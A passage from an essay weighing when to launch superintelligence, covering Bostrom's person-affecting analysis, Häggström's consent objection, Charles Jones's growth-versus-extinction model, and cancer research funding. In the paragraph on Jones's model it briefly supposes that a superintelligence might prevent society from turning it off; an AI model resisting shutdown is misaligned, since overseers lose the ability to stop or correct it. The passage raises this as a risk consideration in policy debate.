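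Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and the person-affecting view gives this no weight. One critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of living forever.

Bostrom answers that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and is worth studying separately for that reason. He adds that governments care much more about their present citizens than about all the people who might ever live. His critic replies that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all, and that governments do plan for climate change and nuclear waste.

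Even a little concern for later generations would make people wait much longer to launch superintelligence. Suppose they would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. In a simple model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom cites, the risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, people should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. Individual deaths don't count in this calculation, so millions of deaths from cancer would be acceptable in exchange for a slightly better chance that humanity survives, which many people would find too extreme in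 the other direction.

### What people want, and whether anyone asks them

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's choice to consider only existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that if anyone objects to the conclusions as reckless, Bostrom can say that they aren't his recommendations. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical summary, and he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this depends on one moral view. The complaint seems fair about how Bostrom presents the paper, but it doesn't show an error in the calculations.

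Häggström also thinks most people's preferences are nothing like those in the model. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. People also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a future for humanity after their own deaths. Bostrom discusses concern for other living people, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young love their grandparents as much as the old love their grandchildren.

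Häggström's main demand is that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. His demand uses Bostrom's own comparison to surgery against him, since a surgeon who operated without the patient's consent would be committing a crime, even if the operation was likely to help.

Bostrom told another critic that analysing a patient's options doesn't take the decision away from the patient. That is a good defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't justify a company launching superintelligence without asking the other eight billion people it would affect.

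### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured falling research productivity, asks how long society should use a dangerous AI. In his basic model, AI makes the economy grow much faster, but each year of using it carries a small chance of extinction. If society stops using AI, it keeps the gains.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, this ratio rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less. They should stop when

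value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk = 10.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, people should use AI for 40 years. They would face a 33% chance of extinction and, if they survived, would be 55 times as rich. If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster, so that welfare can never rise above a fixed limit, they should stop after about four and a half years, after taking a 4% risk of extinction.

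As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should accept much more risk from AI if it makes them live longer as well as making them richer. A tenth car is worth less than the first, but ten more healthy years can be worth a lot even to someone who is already rich. Cures are therefore a much better reason to take risks with AI than wealth is. If human-led medicine could provide the same cures, it would remove much of that reason.

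The AI in Jones's model is safer than the one in Bostrom's in one respect, because society can turn it off, but a superintelligence might prevent that. More recent work on the economics of AI risk suggests that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger over the next decade is justified, even if only the welfare of people already alive counts. So even a selfish person has good reason to pay for safety research, whatever she thinks about the best launch date.

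### Choosing to wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as saying she would rather wait a little longer for a cure, even if that meant losing her fertility and living with the risk. She wants people to approach AI more carefully, so that in curing cancer "we do not lose the things that make cancer worth curing".

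Her statement is a useful reply to anyone who says that slowing AI down means ignoring the sick, because she stands to lose from delay herself and still prefers it. But she can speak only for herself, and a woman whose cancer has already spread might reasonably choose differently. Pierson also asks for only "a little longer", which is compatible with the kind of one- or two-year pause Bostrom recommends. They may disagree more about what extra life is worth than about how long the delay should be.

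Researchers can keep using specialised AI to work on cures even if superintelligence is delayed. If it produces better treatments, it will save patients now and reduce the harm done by the delay. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people do it.

For cancer, human-led research is therefore an alternative to launching superintelligence. It has achieved much less against ageing, where the choice is closer to one between superintelligence and nothing. Some of Bostrom's critics suggest that people who would die during a delay could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain for this, but hardly anyone uses them, and nobody knows whether revival is possible.

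Bostrom points out that specialised AI could help people make new biological weapons, which would raise death rates and make a long wait more harmful. A model that designs useful proteins may also be able to design harmful ones, so relying on specialised AI would still require safeguards.

### Whether the money would otherwise go to medicine

Javorsky compares the $540 billion going into superintelligence with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget, which suggests that society has its priorities wrong. But if a ban stopped AI data centre construction, most of the money would probably go to whatever looked most profitable next. Some might go to biotech, but investors have no special reason to choose a cancer laboratory over a software company or an office building.

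The institute's budget also leaves out most private research. The 16 large drug companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied spent a combined average of about $77 billion a year, more than ten times the institute's budget, although only part of it went to cancer. At their average cost of roughly $6 billion per new drug, $540 billion would pay for about 90 drugs, assuming costs didn't rise as companies competed for the same scientists and trial patients. That is slightly more than the 79 launched worldwide in 2025. Doubling the world's output of new drugs for a year would be wonderful, but it wouldn't come close to curing all cancer.

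Governments could double the National Cancer Institute's budget with a 1.3% tax on the construction of AI data centres. The tax would barely slow AI development, so people who want superintelligence soon and people who want to wait could both support it.
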